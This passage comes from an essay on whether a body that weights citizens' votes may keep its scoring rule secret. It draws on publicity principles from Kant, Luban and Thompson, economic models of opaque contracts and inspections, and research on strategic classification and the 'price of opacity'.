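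Eggleston argues that even the weakest version fails, for two reasons. One is that it begs the question. Adopting or teaching a theory is an act, and consequentialists judge all acts by their consequences. Anyone who requires that a theory never imply that people should abandon it is assuming that consequentialists are wrong about these acts.

His other reason is that the requirement is too demanding. Some theories, including common-sense morality, require people to prevent disasters when doing so takes only a modest sacrifice. If someone could prevent a disaster only by doing something that makes everyone stop believing such a theory, the theory would require that act, so it violates even the weakest ban. Eggleston constructs a similar case against Kant's moral theory, in which a person can avoid lying only by causing all rational beings to give the theory up. The only theories that pass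 are those that rank continued belief in them above every other value, including people's lives, and Eggleston considers these unreasonable.

This is a strong argument against making publicity a condition that every moral theory must meet, but it only slightly weakens the case for public weights. Eggleston's cases need only be conceivable, and he admits that they are unlikely to arise in practice, whereas someone designing a weighting rule has to deal with probable circumstances. He also accepts that publicity can be a substantive moral claim within a wider moral view, and that a version concerned with the actual world might be useful. The case for public weights is a claim of this kind, because it starts from the view that citizens jointly own political power. Eggleston's argument still shows that publicity can sometimes give way to other values, so a designer shouldn't treat it as absolute.

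Eggleston is less convincing on civic republicanism, the view that freedom consists in not being dominated. For the philosopher Philip Pettit, one person dominates another by having power over them without being forced to track their interests. Eggleston replies that a secret might serve the common interest, and that the power would then not count as domination. But Pettit asks that lawmakers be "forced to track" interests that people could openly avow. The operators of a secret rule therefore dominate Ben, even if they mean well, unless somebody who can see the rule can make them change it.

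### Cholbi on burdens

Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, agrees that the familiar objections to esoteric morality fail. Critics who call it a contradiction in terms are trying to settle a moral question by definition. A consequentialist can answer complaints about deception and elitism by saying that these are usually, but not always, wrong. Critics also say it is unfair to hold people to standards they cannot know, but a consequentialist can decline to blame anyone for following the public standards.

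Cholbi's own objection is that a theorist who never consults the people a moral theory affects is missing evidence. Any moral theory gives people certain benefits and burdens, and justifying the theory partly involves showing that these are acceptable. How heavy a burden is depends partly on how it feels, which outsiders often cannot tell without asking. One of Cholbi's examples of an experience that outsiders cannot properly judge is having real influence over the policies of one's community. The inquiry has to start with people's testimony, although they can be wrong about their own burdens. Dickens's Scrooge, for example, finds ordinary moral demands excessive and does not notice what he demands of his clerk.

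The operators of a weighting rule could get around this by asking a sample of people what it would be like to have a third of a neighbour's influence, and then choosing the criterion in private. Cholbi anticipates this move and argues that once insiders accept what outsiders say about their own burdens, they can ignore outsiders' opinions about the rest of the theory only by claiming that those opinions are unreasonable.

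This step looks weak as a general argument, because a doctor can trust a patient's report of pain and still ignore the patient's opinion about where to cut. It is much stronger against a responsiveness rule, because the operators would have to claim that Ben's opinions deserve less attention. Their evidence would be his score, so they would be using the rule to decide who is fit to criticise it.

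Cholbi also replies to Eggleston that people who all accept a theory could openly agree that some of them should stop reasoning by it to avert a disaster, much as a constitution can allow a president to suspend some of its provisions in a crisis. This doesn't fully answer Eggleston, whose examples involve people who stop believing the theory altogether. But a group could do something similar with a weighting rule by openly agreeing that its members will not know certain things.

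### Kant's test and two policies

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for such secrets in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. In a fuller explanation, quoted in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Kant says a maxim fails if revealing it would defeat the person's own purpose or inevitably provoke universal opposition. The public in this test is an imagined, ideally rational one. The test can only rule maxims out, so a maxim that passes may still be unjust.

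Kant's test seems to separate two policies that a weighting authority might adopt:

- "We will test you at times we do not announce."
- "We weight you by a criterion you must never learn."

The authority can publish its policy of unannounced tests and still carry it out, because the policy is meant to let Ben know that a test could come on any day. Publishing the full maxim behind the policy of keeping the criterion secret would end that policy, because the authority would have to state the criterion.

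A critic can object that the result depends on how the rule is worded. The authority could publish the sentence about a secret criterion without stating the criterion. And the full plan for an unannounced test includes a date, say 3 March, that the authority can't reveal beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the legal philosopher David Luban, identifies this as a general problem with Kant's test. The more generally a maxim is described, the more likely it is to pass, and Kant never says how general the description should be. Even Sidgwick's doctrine of secrecy about secrecy might pass if he described it as the principle that any means are appropriate if they serve the utilitarian ideal.

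We can save the distinction by looking at what each published sentence leaves out. The sentence about unannounced tests leaves out the date, and Ben has no more reason to object to 3 March than to 9 October, unless the testers have chosen, for instance, a religious holiday that only some people observe. The other sentence leaves out the criterion, and Ben's reasons for objecting would be completely different depending on whether the criterion is that sound arguments move you, that you agree with the testers, or that you speak like an educated person. Ben can therefore learn nearly everything he needs to judge the policy from the sentence about unannounced tests, but almost nothing from the sentence about a secret criterion. He will also learn the date on the day and can complain about it afterwards, but he must never learn the criterion, so he has no such chance to complain about it.

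A published description is specific enough if all the ways of filling in its missing details would be about equally acceptable. This condition is an addition to Kant's test, and it leaves borderline cases, but it stops the operators from justifying a secret just by describing it vaguely.

Another weakness of Kant's test is that the stronger a government is, the more of its maxims pass. Kant notes that a ruler with irresistible force can openly announce that rebels will die, because the announcement won't get in the ruler's way. A government could also announce that landowners' votes count double, and the rule would work in public because land titles are hard to fake. An ideal public might still reject that rule, since working in public shows only that a rule doesn't depend on secrecy.

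### Luban and second-order publicity

Luban's essay *The Publicity Principle* (2012), first published in 1996, begins with Kant's call for people to think for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luban suggests that a maxim's failure in public is a sign of injustice only if the process that frustrates the maxim rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. If people reject a doctrine merely because they prefer simple ones, their rejection is weak evidence that the doctrine is unjust.

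Suppose the answer key for the weighting test leaks. If Ben only memorises it, the test has failed, but that gives no reason to think the key was unjust. If he protests that the key classes his main political argument as unsound, and reasonable people agree with him, that does point to an injustice. Both could happen at once, and operators would be tempted to dismiss every protest as an attempt at gaming, so they are poor judges of how their own secret would fare in public. Luban seems to recognise this, since he also argues that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make publicity more likely.

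The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that a democracy may keep something secret if the decision to do so is itself public and accountable. This idea, known as second-order publicity, is central to his defence of secrecy in democracies, which *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* calls seminal. Citizens know that the secret exists, why officials are keeping it and who is answerable for it, but not what it is.

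An extreme example from American law is the "Glomar response", in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists. The public can still debate the grounds for such refusals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Sidgwick's secrecy about secrecy prevents that debate, and so does a false cover story. Luban imagines courts that aim at peace but let people believe they aim at justice, because people then accept rulings more readily. A weighting authority would do something similar if it claimed to reward good reasoning but in fact rewarded willingness to compromise.

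Second-order publicity depends on citizens being able to refuse the secrecy. If a weighted vote approves it, the people favoured by the secret criterion have the most say over whether to keep it secret. The approval would have to come from a vote in which everyone counts equally.

The permitted grounds for secrecy may also expand. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that exceptions based on necessity are hard to contain, because each unforeseen threat becomes a reason to lower the threshold. When the British government used a veto reserved for exceptional cases to withhold Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war, the Information Commissioner warned that requests for such minutes might always be "exceptional". Gaming would make this problem worse, because a military emergency eventually ends but people will always have a reason to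 raise their scores. Almost any fact about a scoring rule helps them a little, so permission to withhold "whatever would help people game the rule" could cover nearly the whole rule.

Mokrosinska concludes that necessity cannot give a state the authority to keep secrets in violation of its own principles. At most, a community may later find no reason to regret what officials did. Following the philosopher David Owen, she calls this vindication rather than justification. A criterion that people must never learn could not even be vindicated, because the community would never know what to judge.

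Applied to a weighting rule, the two principles give these results:

| What the operators hide | Luban's version of Kant's test | Thompson's second-order publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Test dates | Allowed: advance notice would mainly help people prepare for the day | Allowed under an openly adopted policy of unannounced tests |
| Answers to questions of logic and arithmetic | Allowed: crammers would gain, and few people could fairly object to the answers | Allowed if identifiable officials are answerable for the key |
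| Answers to questions about contested values | Not allowed where disclosure would provoke fair objections | Allowed if citizens openly agree to it and can hold the people who write the key to account |
| The criterion | Not allowed if people would have good reason to reject it | Doubtful: citizens would be approving something they could not assess |
| The existence of weights | Not allowed: people could fairly object to unequal votes | Not allowed: nobody could hold the operators to account |

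Thompson's and Luban's principles differ mainly over contested values. Thompson's on its own would let a majority vote to hide a key that classes a minority's best arguments as unsound. Luban's would protect the minority, but somebody has to see the key to judge whether objections to it would be fair, and the operators should not make that judgment. A rule that hid questions about contested values would need reviewers who could read the key and remove questions. Some of those reviewers would have to come from the groups most likely to object.

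## When does hiding a rule reduce gaming?

Luban's and Thompson's principles both allow a weighting authority to keep some secrets, but a secret is hardly worth keeping unless it reduces gaming. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of their subject the examiners would test, so that they would have to study every part. In 2004 Bevan and Hood recommended more randomness in the way England's health service scored its organisations, and compared this to an unseen exam. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer quote both arguments and work out when they hold. Their model describes an employer paying a worker, so applying it to influence over collective decisions extends it beyond its original setting.

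### Two tests and a coin

Suppose the testers have two tests, one on factual evidence and one on the moral arguments that a person's opponents rely on. Ben has 100 hours to prepare, and each hour adds one point to his result on the test he studies for. If the testers tell him that only factual evidence counts, he spends all 100 hours on that test. His score of 100 then makes him look like a far better all-round reasoner than he is.

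Now suppose the testers announce that, after Ben has prepared, they will toss a coin to decide which test counts. His best plan depends on how he feels about risk. Let his payoff be the square root of his score, so each extra point matters less to him than the one before.

| Hours on facts / moral arguments | Possible scores | Average score | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 100 or 0 | 50 | 5.00 |
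| 75 / 25 | 75 or 25 | 50 | 6.83 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 for certain | 50 | 7.07 |

Ben splits his time evenly only because he is risk averse and prefers a sure 50 to a gamble between 100 and 0. His average score is 50 however he divides his time, so someone whose payoff equals the score would gain nothing by splitting.

The testers could have told Ben that both tests count equally and skipped the coin. That might work just as well if he has no reason to favour either test, but it fails once he finds one easier. Suppose he has 90 hours, and he needs two hours to gain a point on moral arguments but only one to gain a point on facts. If the published score is the average of the two tests, he spends all 90 hours on facts, because each point gained on moral arguments would mean two fewer on facts. With the coin, his best plan is to spend 60 hours on facts and 30 on moral arguments, for 60 points and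 15 points, so a third of his time goes to arguments he would otherwise have skipped.

Ana may be the opposite of Ben, quick with moral arguments and slow with facts. If the testers knew this, they could publish a formula for each person that gave double credit for that person's harder subject. Since they don't know, they might offer both formulas and let people choose, but then Ben would pick the one that doubles his credit for facts, his easier subject.

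### Why published formulas fail in the model

Ederer and colleagues prove a general version of this. A worker puts effort *e*<sub>1</sub> into one task and *e*<sub>2</sub> into another. The employer sees only a result for each task, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, which equals the effort plus a random error. For half of all workers, effort costs ½(*e*<sub>1</sub> + *λe*<sub>2</sub>)², and for the other half it costs ½(*λe*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>)², so effort on the harder task is *λ* times as costly. Only the worker knows which task is harder for them.

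The published contracts in the model are linear, meaning they pay a fixed sum plus a set rate for each unit of each result. No such contract, or menu of them, gets both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. One kind always works only on the easier task, as Ben does, even if that task is only slightly easier.

With the opaque contract, the employer commits to a fair coin toss between two pay formulas:

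*w* = *α* + *βx*<sub>1</sub> + *kβx*<sub>2</sub>  or  *w* = *α* + *βx*<sub>2</sub> + *kβx*<sub>1</sub>

The worker knows *α*, *β*, *k* and the odds, but has to choose how to work before learning which formula applies. The number *k* lies between −1 and 1, and the lower it is, the more depends on the coin. When *k* is 0, only one of the two tasks pays. In that case, if the worker puts effort into both tasks at all, the gap between the two efforts is

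gap = ln *λ* / (*rβ*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and *r* measures how much the worker dislikes risk. The gap disappears when both tasks are equally costly (*λ* = 1), and doubling the worker's risk aversion halves it.

Achieving this balance exposes the worker to two extra risks. One is the coin toss itself. The other is measurement error, which partly cancels out when both results count but not when pay depends mostly on one of them. Workers who dislike risk will want higher wages to accept these risks.

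### When the opaque contract is better

Ederer and colleagues show that the opaque contract loses to a published one if any of the following holds:

- The employer knows which task the worker finds easier, and can tailor a published contract to it.
- The worker finds both tasks equally easy, so equal published rates give no reason to neglect either.
- The worker is not risk-averse enough for the coin to produce effort on both tasks.
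- The employer's need for balance is weaker than the worker's preference for the easier task.

Outside these cases, the opaque contract does best when workers only slightly prefer one task and strongly dislike risk, when the employer badly needs both tasks done, and when measurement errors are small or tend to push both results in the same direction. In some extreme versions of these conditions, the employer does almost as well as if each worker's easier task were common knowledge.

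A weighting rule could meet several of the conditions, though risk aversion is doubtful. The testers wouldn't know which kind of argument each person finds easy. They would also probably want balance, since someone who has mastered the statistics on immigration but can't follow any moral argument on the other side is a poor judge of immigration policy.

The model requires pay to be linear once the coin has landed. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that without this restriction, some published contract would always do at least as well as the coin. In Ben's case, the testers could publish the formula (½√facts + ½√moral)². He would again prepare for 60 and 15 points, and he would score 33.75 for certain. He values that as much as a gamble between 60 and 15, although the gamble averages 37.5. An employer could therefore motivate him equally well for less money without a coin.

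Ederer and colleagues reply that such formulas are complicated to describe and hard for workers to understand. That is a fair objection to a formula built around the square root of Ben's score, which also requires the testers to know his attitude to risk. But a weighting authority could use a much simpler nonlinear rule and count only the lower of a person's two results. If it announced this rule, Ben would prepare for 30 points on each test, and so would Ana if she were his mirror image. The rule is easy to understand and produces more balance than the coin did. Its main drawbacks are that one unlucky result can ruin a person's score and that everybody has to take both tests. If tests are expensive, picking one at random saves money, which Ederer and colleagues identify as another advantage of randomizing when a job has many parts.

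### When it is better to announce the test

The coin changed how Ben divided a fixed number of hours. Hiding what a test covers can also change how much people prepare in total, and can make them give up. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses the example of speeding drivers to work out when examiners should announce what they will test.

In a hypothetical example, police can watch 20 miles of a 100-mile road, and drivers pay $50 for each watched mile on which they speed. If nobody knows which miles the police are watching, the expected fine for speeding is 20% of $50, or $10 a mile. A driver who gains $8 a mile by speeding obeys the limit everywhere, while one who gains $15 speeds everywhere. If the police announce which miles they are watching, both drivers slow down for those 20 miles and speed on the rest.

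| | Positions secret | Positions announced |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who gains $8 a mile | obeys on 100 miles | obeys on 20 miles |
| Driver who gains $15 a mile | obeys on 0 miles | obeys on 20 miles |

With these numbers, secrecy prevents more speeding overall if more than a fifth of drivers are the $8 kind. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, since both kinds of driver just compare the average fine with the gain.

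Lazear applies the same reasoning to schools. Students who learn easily will study the whole subject if they don't know what the exam covers. Students who find learning hard may decide that each topic is too unlikely to come up to be worth the effort, and study nothing. Announcing exactly what the exam requires is better for them, because they will at least learn that.

Under a weighting rule, the people who find it hardest to prepare would include those who work long hours, look after relatives or left school early. Hiding the topics could lead them to stop preparing, which would shift influence towards people with free time. Announcing the topics would give them a manageable amount to prepare. The authority would have to choose one policy for everyone, because telling only some people the topics would make people compete for influence under different conditions.

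Lazear's argument for announcing what will be tested also depends on the test's purpose. It is strong if the weighting authority mainly wants people to learn about their opponents' arguments, just as a teacher is pleased if struggling students learn a fifth of the subject. It is much weaker if the authority only wants accurate weights, because judging how people reason about all 100 topics from their results on 20 announced ones will overrate everyone who studied only those 20.

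Police forces combine public announcements with random enforcement. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) studied crackdowns, which are short periods of intense checking. They found that random crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for police with limited resources, and that Belgian traffic data support the theory. The crackdowns they describe, such as sobriety checkpoints for drivers, are also publicised, so the people affected know about them before deciding whether to break the law.

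### Unpredictable inspections in Chile

A field experiment in Chile gives some of the clearest evidence that unpredictability can reduce cheating. The government bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. In *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018) worked with the national fisheries service to randomly vary how often inspectors visited street markets and whether the visits followed a predictable schedule. Because vendors would lie to officials, the researchers sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake.

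Predictable inspections did little to reduce sales. Vendors hid the hake and sold it to customers who asked, or kept it on ice and said they had bought it in August, when it was still legal. Unpredictable inspections cut sales much more, even after the researchers counted the hidden and frozen fish. More frequent inspections backfired because vendors learned the inspectors' routine sooner and got better at cheating.

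The experiment's design resembles the choice facing a weighting authority, although selling illegal fish is very different from exaggerating one's open-mindedness. All the vendors faced the same ban, and the inspectors hid only the timing of their visits. The result on frequency is a warning for testers, because people learn from each test what tests are like. An authority that tests Ben every month with the same sort of question may reveal its methods faster than one that tests him once a year.

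Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak also tried a measure without secrecy, a campaign telling consumers why they shouldn't buy hake in September. It achieved about two-thirds of the gains from random inspections and was almost as cost-effective.

An inspection that nobody expects catches people without deterring them. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspections on public transport, describes this trade-off. Passengers can see and avoid uniformed inspectors, but the uniforms also remind everyone that inspections happen. Plainclothes inspectors are harder to avoid and may catch more offenders, but they deter fewer people. A weighting authority that wants unannounced tests to change how people prepare therefore has to tell them that it uses such tests.

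### Hiding the odds as well

In the coin scheme, people know both formulas and the odds, and the employer hides only the result of the draw. A secret weighting rule would usually hide much more. In *Ambiguous Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2023) study contracts in which workers know the possible pay formulas but not how likely each one is. They assume workers judge each option by its worst case.

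If Ben thought this way and knew only that one of the two tests would count, he would prepare for 30 points on each, because any other plan would lower his worst-case score. That split is more even than the one he chose when he knew the odds. Dütting and colleagues show that an employer's gain from this kind of ambiguity can be arbitrarily large.

But the gain vanishes if workers can randomise their own choices. Suppose Ben cares only about his average score in the worst case. He can roll a die and spend all 90 hours on facts if it shows 1 or 2, and all 90 on moral arguments otherwise. He averages 30 either way, which is a third of 90 if facts count and two-thirds of 45 if moral arguments count. He gets the same guarantee as before while preparing for only one test.

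Some kinds of ambiguity achieve nothing, even with the most cautious people. A salesperson who doesn't know whether the commission will be 10% or 15% can simply plan for 10%, which is always the worst case. Dütting and colleagues prove that an employer gains nothing from ambiguity between contracts when one of them always pays at least as much as the other. By the same reasoning, a weighting authority would gain little by hiding how steeply weight rises with the score. Hiding the rule can help only if it leaves people unsure which kind of preparation will raise their weight.

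Hiding the odds also makes it easier to mislead people. *Opaque Contracts* (2023) describes a firm that tells all its workers that bonuses will be high or low with equal probability, so they all work as hard as they would for an average bonus. The firm has already assigned high bonuses to one division and low bonuses to the other. Unlike the coin scheme, this one works better when workers do not mind risk, because the firm gains from the difference between what they expect and what they get. It works only if they believe the firm and can't find out which division they are in. A weighting authority could do the same by deciding to give Ben's district the test its residents find harder, then telling everyone that either test might count. People would probably work this out after a few votes and would then have good reason to distrust any draw the authority held.

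People who know neither the formulas nor the odds must guess what the authority rewards, and some will guess wrong. Research on strategic classification finds that these wrong guesses cause much of the harm from secrecy.

### From wages to votes

The coin scheme balances preparation only if people dislike risk. Most people probably dislike risking their income, but influence over a vote is different because, in a large electorate, a person's chance of changing the result is very small and roughly proportional to their weight. Someone who wants influence only to change results should care about their average weight and be nearly indifferent to risk, so they would respond to the coin by preparing only for the easier test.

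In a small group, the coin can even make uneven preparation the better choice. When Ana had a weight of 0.6 and Cem 0.2, Ben needed a weight above 0.4 to block her, which means more than 40 points if 100 points give a weight of 1. Reaching 40 on both tests would take 120 hours, and he has 90. If he only wants to block Ana, preparing for 30 points on each test guarantees failure, while spending all his time on facts gives him an even chance. Fear of an embarrassingly low score could still lead people to prepare more evenly, though less so if the authority keeps individual scores confidential.

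Risk is also harder to compensate for when the reward is voting weight. An employer can compensate workers for an unlucky draw by paying everyone more, but an authority cannot give everyone a larger share of the same vote. If Ben has prepared for 60 and 15 points and Ana for 15 and 60, the coin gives one of them four times the weight of the other, though neither is the better reasoner overall. If they disagree about the proposal, the coin may well decide the result. A fresh draw for each vote would even this out over time, but would do little for whoever loses an important vote.

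A large pool of questions is more promising because it doesn't rely on risk aversion. Ederer and colleagues assume that effort on either task is useful to the employer, so a worker can neglect a task but cannot fake it. Ben can fake his results by memorising the answer key, and a coin toss between two tests he can cram for would only make him cram for both. Suppose he needs 15 minutes to memorise each argument and whether the testers class it as sound. If the test uses 20 known arguments, he can memorise them in five hours. If the testers instead draw 20 arguments from a pool of 400, memorising the pool takes 100 hours. If he could learn to recognise bad arguments in 60 hours, learning would be the faster way to a high score. The pool would have to be varied enough that he couldn't score well by learning a few superficial patterns.

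The testers could publish all 400 arguments with their classifications and hide only which 20 they will use. Ben could then challenge the classification he thinks is wrong before it affects his weight. If people rate one another's reasoning, the testers might also hide who assesses whom. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) models teams whose members can detect one another's lack of effort, and shows that an employer can secure effort more cheaply by assigning tasks at random and keeping the assignments confidential. In both cases, the authority can publish the criterion, the formula and the odds of every draw, and keep only the outcome of the draw secret until people have prepared.

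## When does hiding a rule make its results worse?

When an authority hides its rule, people's wrong guesses about it can do more harm than gaming would have done under a published rule. Drawing questions from a published pool is different because people still know the rule. Researchers study when hiding a rule does more harm in strategic classification, the field concerned with decision rules whose subjects change their observable features to get a better decision. Their usual examples are loans and college admissions, and nobody seems to have applied this work to voting weights.

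*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model. It begins with a finding that children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. A school could use the number of books to choose among applicants, but once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody reads.

The model is a game with two moves. The operators publish a rule that accepts some people and refuses others. Each person then decides whether to change their features, at some loss to themselves. Acceptance is worth 1 and refusal −1, so people change only if doing so gets them accepted and the loss is less than 2. The operators want each decision to match what the person deserved before making any changes, so they have to allow for those changes when they choose the rule.

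How well the operators can do this depends on what they know about the costs of gaming. If those costs work like the price of extra books, Hardt and colleagues' method can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy. For costs in general, they prove that even an approximately best rule can be too hard to compute. They also tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the researchers had the costs somewhat wrong. A weighting authority would know less about the costs than these researchers did, since nobody has measured what it costs to fake open-mindedness.

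Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust answer to gaming, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. But they allow that the analysis may show secrecy is necessary in some cases.

### A cutoff of 0.7

Suppose a weighting authority wants to give full weight to everyone whose honest score is at least 0.5 and a low minimum weight to everyone else. Honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. People below 0.5 can inflate their scores by just under 0.2, and people at 0.5 or above can inflate theirs by the full 0.2, perhaps because understanding an argument makes it slightly easier to fake a response to it.

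If the authority publishes a cutoff of 0.7, everybody gets the right weight, because everyone at 0.5 or above can reach the cutoff and nobody else can.

Now suppose the authority keeps the same 0.7 cutoff secret and people guess that it is 0.6. Those between 0.5 and 0.6 inflate their scores only to 0.6. Those between 0.6 and 0.7 think they have already passed, so they do nothing. All of them could have reached 0.7 and deserve full weight, but the authority denies it to them.

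| Cutoff | How people respond | Who gets the wrong weight | Share of all people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, published | inflate to 0.7 if they can | nobody | 0% |
| 0.7, hidden | guess 0.6 | those from 0.5 to 0.7, refused | 20% |
| 0.7, hidden | guess 0.8 | those from 0.5 to 0.6, refused | 10% |
| 0.5, published | inflate to 0.5 if they can | those from 0.3 to 0.5, accepted | 20% |
| 0.5, hidden | nobody inflates | nobody | 0% |

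Guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. A guess of 0.69 does as much damage as a guess of 0.6, because everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 falls short. A guess of 0.71 harms only those between 0.5 and 0.51, who give up because they wrongly conclude that they cannot pass.

These results assume that people trust their guesses and do no more than they think necessary. Someone who knew they were guessing would probably leave a margin. If everyone inflated as far as they could, the hidden cutoff of 0.7 would sort people correctly again, though many who were already above it would have wasted their effort.

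### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure the harm from wrong guesses. They take a robust rule, meaning one that already allows for gaming, and define the price of opacity as

price of opacity = (error rate when people respond to their guess) − (error rate when people respond to the actual rule)

When people guess 0.6 and the cutoff is 0.7, the price is 20% − 0%, or 20 percentage points.

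When a rule is hidden, some people get a different result because they respond to a guess about it. If their share of the population is more than twice the error rate of the published rule, hiding the rule is guaranteed to make it less accurate.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result changes when the rule is hidden goes from acceptance to refusal. Each change creates a mistake if the person deserved acceptance and corrects one if they did not. If the published rule is wrong about 5% of people, hiding it can correct the results of at most 5%. If hiding it changes the results of more than 10%, it must therefore create more mistakes than it corrects, which explains the factor of two.

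Hiding a rule can also improve its results. Suppose the authority sets a cutoff of 0.5 without allowing for gaming. If it publishes the cutoff, people between 0.3 and 0.5 inflate their scores and get full weight they don't deserve. If it hides the cutoff and people guess 0.4, none of them inflate their scores enough to reach 0.5, and the errors disappear, an improvement of 20 points. With the 0.7 cutoff, the authority had already allowed for gaming correctly, so secrecy made its adjustment inaccurate.

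Ghalme and colleagues simulated how the extra error from hiding a rule changes as people learn more about it. They drew scores from a bell curve and counted the upper half as qualified. Each simulated person saw some examples of other people's scores and results, guessed the rule from them, and acted on the guess. With very few examples, hiding the rule added about 50 percentage points of error. This fell to about 30 points at around 100 examples and stayed there, even though the guessed rule by then would have classified almost everyone's original score the same way as the real one. People who inflate their scores bunch just above the cutoff they have guessed, so if the guess is slightly too low, many of them fail.

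They then used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform, with six features that applicants might change, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 points when applicants had seen few examples, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. This effect is much smaller than in the simulation and is probably a better guide to real rules, though the applicants' responses were still simulated. When applicants had little information, the hidden rule refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved had they known it.

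Prosper's data also include a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could work out what individual applicants would learn from their contacts. One applicant would have got a loan without changing anything. But nearly all of that applicant's contacts had been refused, so the applicant misjudged the rule, made changes, and was refused too. Another could have qualified easily but had too few contacts to learn this, and so changed nothing.

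A hidden weighting rule would probably have the same effect. Ana may know dozens of people who have taken the test and can compare results with them, while Cem may know two. Keeping individual scores confidential protects people like Ben from humiliation, but it would make this inequality worse, because people would then learn about the rule only from friends willing to share their scores.

### Comparing the right pair of rules

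The price of opacity compares the results of a single rule when it is hidden and when it is published. But an authority deciding whether to keep its rule secret would use a different rule in each case. If it expected secrecy to stop all faking, it would hide a cutoff of 0.5, which works perfectly in the example without anyone having to fake anything.

The published cutoff of 0.7, by contrast, works only if people inflate their scores. Someone with an honest score of 0.6 deserves full weight but gets it only by exaggerating. Suppose that 80% of people inflate their scores under the published rule and the rest refuse to. The authority then wrongly denies full weight to a fifth of those between 0.5 and 0.7, or 4% of everyone. A hidden cutoff of 0.5 does better if fewer than 20% inflate their scores under secrecy, and worse if more do. Only evidence such as a field test in Kenya can show how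 many people inflate their scores, and by how much, under each policy.

Hardt and colleagues' approach of raising the cutoff is also less attractive on moral grounds for weights than for loans, even where it sorts people accurately on average. It matters little if a creditworthy applicant has to rearrange some credit cards to get a loan. But a raised cutoff on a test of responsiveness to reasons would take influence from people because they were unwilling to pretend, and that unwillingness seems a bad thing to penalise.

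Ghalme and colleagues show that an authority that can predict how people will respond to a hidden rule can learn a rule suited to that response, but even the best such rule may still be poor. If everyone guesses that the cutoff is 0.6, people with honest scores between 0.4 and 0.6 all end up at 0.6, where the authority cannot tell them apart. Whether it accepts or refuses them all, it is wrong about 10% of the population. The authority also usually would not know what people had guessed, because hiding the rule removes its best means of predicting their behaviour.

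### Guessing from past votes

A weighting rule would be used for many votes, and people would use earlier votes to guess what counts now. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study this situation in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* People arrive one at a time, and the operators may change the rule after each person. Nobody sees the current rule, so each person responds to a weighted average of the past ones. The most recent past rule has weight 1, the one before it has weight *γ*, the one before that *γ*², and so on, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. If *γ* is near 0, people respond almost entirely to the most recent past rule. If it is near 1, they give almost equal weight to every past rule.

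They also use *k*<sub>in</sub> to measure how easily different people can come to look the same. It is the largest number of different starting profiles from which people can arrive at one observable profile. If dogmatists, flatterers, bored people and careful reasoners can all give the same noncommittal answers, and nobody else can, *k*<sub>in</sub> is 4 for that test (assuming no other set of answers can be given by more kinds of people).

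Shao and colleagues show that hiding the rule can multiply the operators' worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − *γ*) or by *k*<sub>in</sub>, depending on the circumstances. With *γ* = 0.9, the first factor is 10. They also give a method that limits the increase to roughly the product of the two factors.

The factor 1/(1 − *γ*) comes from people's memory. If the authority has long rewarded the wrong answers and then switches to the right rule, people go on giving the old answers until the new rule outweighs the old one in their average. That takes 7 rounds if *γ* is 0.9 and 69 rounds if *γ* is 0.99, and the authority can make a mistake in each round. If it had published the new rule, people would have adjusted at once. Shao and colleagues' method handles this delay by changing the rule rarely, waiting for 12 mistakes before each change when *γ* is 0.9. An authority that kept changing a secret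 rule to stay ahead of cheats would therefore make its problem worse.

The factor *k*<sub>in</sub> comes from lost evidence. Under a published rule, people who can see that they have no way to pass usually don't bother to fake. If the authority refuses one of them by mistake, it sees their honest answers and can learn from them. Under a hidden rule, the same people may switch to noncommittal answers, hoping these will help. The authority then learns that it wrongly refused someone who gave those answers, but not which of the four kinds of people it refused. The same problem arises under a published rule if people change their answers when they have nothing to gain.

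These are worst-case results, and they rest on several assumptions:

- Some rule among those the operators are considering would make no mistakes if everyone responded to it.
- The operators do not choose their rules at random.
- People arrive in whatever order causes the most mistakes.
- After each decision, the operators learn what the person deserved.

A real authority might do much better than the worst case, especially if it had only a few candidate rules, because one of Shao and colleagues' methods limits mistakes to roughly the number of candidate rules. But it might do worse if people sometimes try answers that have worked less well in the past, because mistakes can then continue without limit, even with only two candidate rules.

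The last assumption is the hardest to meet. A bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, but a weighting authority has no comparable way to find out that Cem deserved more influence than it gave him. It cannot correct mistakes it never learns of, whether the rule is public or secret, but under a published rule Cem can at least point out a mistake himself.

### Revealing a random draw

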